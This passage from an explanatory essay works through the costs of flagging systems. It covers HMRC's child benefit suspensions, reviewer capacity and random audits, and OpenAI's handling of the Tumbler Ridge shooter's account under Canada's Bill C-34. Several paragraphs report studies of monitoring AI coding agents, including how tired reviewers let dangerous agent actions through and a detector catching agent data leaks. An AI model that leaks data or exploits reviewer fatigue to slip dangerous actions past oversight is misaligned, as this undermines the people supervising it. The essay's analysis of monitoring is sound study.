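| £300 | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| £2,000 | 23.7% | 47.2% |

The last column is there because £6,660 is nearly three years of benefit for a family with two children. HMRC is probably counting years of payments it would otherwise have made, which is reasonable if nothing else would have stopped them. If another check would have caught these families within a year, B would be closer to £2,340, which is one year's benefit.

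About 39% of the suspended claims with a known outcome were ineligible. That is well above most of the thresholds in the table but below the 47% threshold for a suspension that does £2,000 of harm and saves only a year's benefit.

The £50 is a guess, and HMRC's forecast suggests a higher figure. HMRC expected to spend £28 million over five years on this scheme and some smaller checks, and to find about 75,000 ineligible claims through the travel match. At the pilot's success rate, finding that many would take about 123,000 enquiries, so each would cost at most £230. Raising R from £50 to £230 raises the threshold from 0.8% to 3.5% if flags are harmless, but only from 24% to 26% if they do £2,000 of harm. An accurate estimate of R therefore matters more when flags are nearly harmless.

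Even with an average of 39%, suspension may also not be worthwhile for some groups. At most 10% of the flagged claimants in Northern Ireland were ineligible. At that rate, suspending them was worthwhile only if the harm to each eligible family was less than about £680. HMRC at first excluded everyone in Northern Ireland from the second rollout, but in April 2026 it brought back those who had travelled anywhere except the Republic of Ireland, because their rate of ineligible claims was similar to the rest of the UK's.

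### Why the break-even figure misleads

HMRC saved about £4,200 for each eligible family it suspended. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the rollout was worthwhile as long as a suspension did the average family less than roughly £4,200 of harm. But HMRC could have run the same match with a payroll check before any letter and a month's notice before it stopped a payment, as it does now.

Paying the 9,010 ineligible claims for another month would have cost between £1.1 million and £1.8 million, depending on whether the families had one child or two. If the payroll check had already cleared 5,327 families, notice would have protected up to 8,829 more, at a cost of £120 to £200 per family. If only half of them had replied in time, the cost would have been £240 to £400 per family protected.

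So the break-even figure for suspending families without notice is at most a few hundred pounds, not £4,200. Anyone defending the decision would have to argue that losing the benefit for several weeks and having to get it reinstated did the average family harm worth less than that amount.

The payroll check has a drawback too, because it can wrongly clear people who live abroad. By the same rule, if a suspension does £300 of harm, the check is worthwhile as long as fewer than 5% of the people it clears are ineligible. HMRC says the simplified check it used in the autumn was less robust than the pilot's, so HMRC should re-examine a sample of the people the simplified check cleared.

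### When more flags find fewer real cases

Suppose a system flags 80% of real cases and reviewers catch 90% of those, so the organisation finds 72% of real cases. A manager worried about misses lowers the threshold, and the system now flags 90% of real cases. But the reviewers have many more files to read, and their catch rate falls to 70%, so the organisation now finds only 63%.

In the example of 100,000 people with 500 real cases, that means reviewers find 315 cases instead of 360. The lower threshold would have helped only if the reviewers had kept their catch rate above 80%. A manager can measure the catch rate with planted cases before and after changing the threshold, ideally trying the change in one office first.

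*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this problem for people who approve the actions of AI coding agents. A model scored 125 actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge, and passed the riskier ones to a simulated reviewer. In one version, the reviewer was 100% reliable for the first 25 reviews, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%.

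When the model sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. At the best setting, it sent 64% of all actions, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. With a reviewer who made no mistakes in the first 50 reviews, the best setting was to send 72% of all actions, which let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when the model sent everything.

As Turan acknowledges, this pattern follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire, and nobody has fitted the fatigue curve to real people. But the simulation shows how much can depend on that assumption. When Turan ignored fatigue and counted the worst misses as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy was to send almost everything to reviewers.

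### Comparing the remedies

An organisation with too many flags can add a second check, cap the number of flags, hire reviewers or make each flag less harmful. The table applies each remedy to the lower threshold in the last example, assuming that this threshold also raises the false positive rate from 2% to 5%. A flag that reaches a reviewer does an innocent person £300 of harm, or £50 with gentler treatment.

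| | Cases reviewed | Real cases found | Innocent people reviewed | Harm to innocent people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 2,390 | 360 | 1,990 | £597,000 |
| Lower threshold | 5,425 | 315 | 4,975 | £1,493,000 |
| Lower threshold, second check | 1,420 | 385 | 995 | £299,000 |
| Lower threshold, cap of 2,390 | 2,390 | 360 | 1,990 | £597,000 |
| Lower threshold, more reviewers | 5,425 | 405 | 4,975 | £1,493,000 |
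| Lower threshold, gentler treatment | 5,425 | 315 | 4,975 | £249,000 |

The second check does well here because I assumed that it removes 80% of the wrong flags and only 5% of the correct ones.

Whether a real check performs that well depends mostly on whether it uses information the first system lacked, as HMRC's payroll check did. That check removed 13% of the investigated matches in the pilot and 22% in the first rollout. Anthropic's second check on its coding agent prevented about 95% of the wrong blocks but more than doubled the share of dangerous actions missed.

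A cap on reviews is quick to introduce and protects reviewers' attention, but it only works if the system ranks cases well. *CT0* (2026) tested a cybersecurity model on 1.6 million alerts, combined into about 47,000 groups. With room to review a quarter of the groups, the model's ranking kept only 6% of those linked to real attacks. Ranking groups by the number of alerts kept 42%, and choosing at random would have kept about 25%. The model's input was little more than the type of alert and a rough count, so other models may do much better. But an organisation should compare its ranking with a random one before using a cap to discard cases.

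Of the options in the table, hiring reviewers finds the most real cases. It finds 45 more than the original threshold, but it requires reviewing 3,035 more people, nearly all of them innocent. At £50 per review and £300 per wrong flag, each extra real case costs about £23,000. Hiring makes more sense when a team is leaving strong flags unread.

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) calculates the best results a system can achieve at each level of review capacity, so a manager setting the budget can see what another reviewer would add. But it assumes reviewers are always right, so it will make large volumes of review look better than they are.

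Gentler treatment reduces the harm more than any other remedy in the table, though it doesn't recover the 45 real cases that tired reviewers miss. It also lets an organisation set different thresholds for different actions. If a letter asking for proof of residence does £30 of harm, HMRC could send one to anyone with at least a 1.2% chance of being ineligible, and stop payments only when that chance is above 24%.

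*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* reports that a detector monitoring AI agents caught most leaks at a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless actions in a control set. A stricter threshold, which the paper describes as more suitable for halting an agent, caught only 21% of leaks but flagged just 0.1% of actions in sessions where the agent had refused to leak anything. A developer could use the looser threshold to request a second look and the stricter one to stop the agent.

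### Checking cases that nobody flagged

These calculations are reliable only if the organisation knows how many real cases it misses. Reviewers normally see only flagged cases, so the organisation also has to check a random sample of unflagged ones.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), which tests AI systems that sort security alerts, reports how often a dismissed alert is harmless. This figure can be high even when a system misses many real cases. With the original threshold in the example, 100 of the 97,610 unflagged people are real cases, so 99.9% of the unflagged people are innocent even though the system has missed a fifth of the real cases. If it flagged nobody, the figure would still be 99.5%.

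Random checks need large samples when real cases are rare. A sample of 1,000 unflagged people would contain about one real case, and would have a 36% chance of containing none. If reviewers found none, the system could still be missing almost 300 real cases and catching only 58% of the total. A sample of 10,000 would contain about ten real cases, enough for a rough estimate, but at £50 per review it would cost £500,000.

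An organisation can spend less on review by checking a larger share of the cases just below the threshold, where most misses probably are, and a smaller share of the rest. When it estimates the total number of misses, it has to give each case from the lightly sampled group more weight. It shouldn't skip that group altogether, because a new kind of fraud may get very low scores.

Nearly everyone in these random samples is innocent and did nothing to attract attention, so the checks should use only existing records wherever possible. Suspending payments to a random sample of families would teach HMRC a lot about the cases it misses, but would be hard to justify.

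### Limits that savings can't override

Some people object to the whole calculation because they believe innocent people have a right not to be seriously harmed, which an agency can't override by saving enough money. Under the rule, a large enough B can justify almost any number of wrong flags for each real case. If finding a real case is worth £1 million and a wrong flag does £2,000 of harm, the threshold is about 0.2%, so the agency could harm nearly 500 innocent people for each real case it finds.

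This problem is worse when the benefit is the sum of many small ones. A saving of £60 million is a pound or two per British taxpayer. If a suspension led to a family's eviction, few people would think millions of such savings made up for it.

The usual reply is that every kind of investigation sometimes targets innocent people, so an absolute right never to be wrongly flagged would end fraud checks and most police work. Victims of fraud and violence also have rights. An agency that refuses to weigh these harms still has to set a threshold, so it makes the same trade-off without showing anyone the numbers.

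This reply works against an absolute right but not against more specific ones. Canadian constitutional law has several such limits. According to Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a law that restricts liberty must not have effects "completely out of sync" with its purpose, and a search must not intrude on privacy more than is reasonably necessary. These limits bind the state rather than private companies, but any organisation can ask whether a less harmful method would achieve the same purpose, a test that HMRC's first rollout would have failed.

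A sensible compromise is to set limits first and use the rule only within them. An agency could promise that nobody will lose regular income before getting a chance to reply, and that it will flag no more than 1% of innocent people a year. In the table, only the version with the second check meets the 1% limit.

The cost of such promises is worth calculating. A month's notice would have cost HMRC little. It would cost a bank much more if the bank suspected a thief was emptying a customer's account, because the money would be gone before the notice ended. The bank could instead freeze the account immediately and promise a review within a day.

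### Tumbler Ridge and the pressure to refer

Limits on flags are hardest to defend after a system has flagged someone who goes on to kill. Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, shot eight people dead in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026 and then killed herself. About 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

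OpenAI's automated systems flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered the account, according to a letter to the Canadian government from OpenAI's vice president of global policy (O'Leary, 2026). The company banned it but did not tell the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence. The ban achieved less than it might have because she had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police named her. The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting.

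OpenAI has since said it would refer the same account today. Its criteria no longer require a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, though O'Leary says work on the new criteria began months before her letter, so the shooting may not explain the whole change. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the current process. Reviewers assess a flagged conversation in context, pass the most worrying cases on for deeper investigation, and notify the police if there is an "imminent and credible risk" to others.

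The company also faces lawsuits. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports claims that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies. In September, British Columbia sued the company in California, asserting that a single phone call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*). No court has ruled on these claims, and the effect of a call would have depended on how the police responded.

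The threshold rule gives the critics some support. Suppose that referring a real attacker has a 20% chance of saving eight lives, each valued at $10 million, so B is $16 million. If a mistaken police visit does $5,000 of harm and each referral takes $1,000 of reviewers' and officers' time, the threshold is about 1 in 2,700, far below any ordinary meaning of "credible and imminent".

But the police might then visit thousands of innocent people for each attacker and start to treat the referrals as routine. If that reduced the chance of preventing an attack from 20% to 2%, the threshold would rise to about 1 in 270. Whether a referral was justified also depends on how many other accounts looked like Van Rootselaar's in June 2025. If there were 10,000 and none of the other users hurt anyone, the chance that a given user would attack was 1 in 10,000, too low to justify a referral even by the first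 calculation. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing the number of similar accounts.

According to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, the government introduced the bill on 10 June 2026. The first-reading text from the Parliament of Canada would require a chatbot to interrupt a conversation if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. Companies would have to disclose any criteria they have for notifying the police and how many notifications they made. The bill's duties for chatbots don't include reporting users to the police, though later regulations could add further measures for such emergencies.

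British Columbia's attorney general said the bill fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The law clinic CIPPIC sees a more basic failure in Parliament never having set clear rules for what AI companies must do when their systems detect danger. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, by contrast, argues that the disclosure rule will encourage companies to give the police private conversations that officers would otherwise need a judge's permission to see.

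That concern is plausible because AI companies, like child-protection agencies, face far more criticism for a missed case than for a needless referral. The disclosure rule could add to this imbalance because it covers the number of notifications but not specifically how many proved mistaken. As of 5 December 2026, the bill was still in committee, with amendments due in the new year, according to *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (howardalaw, 2026). A useful amendment would require police to tell companies the outcome of each referral, and companies to publish the totals.
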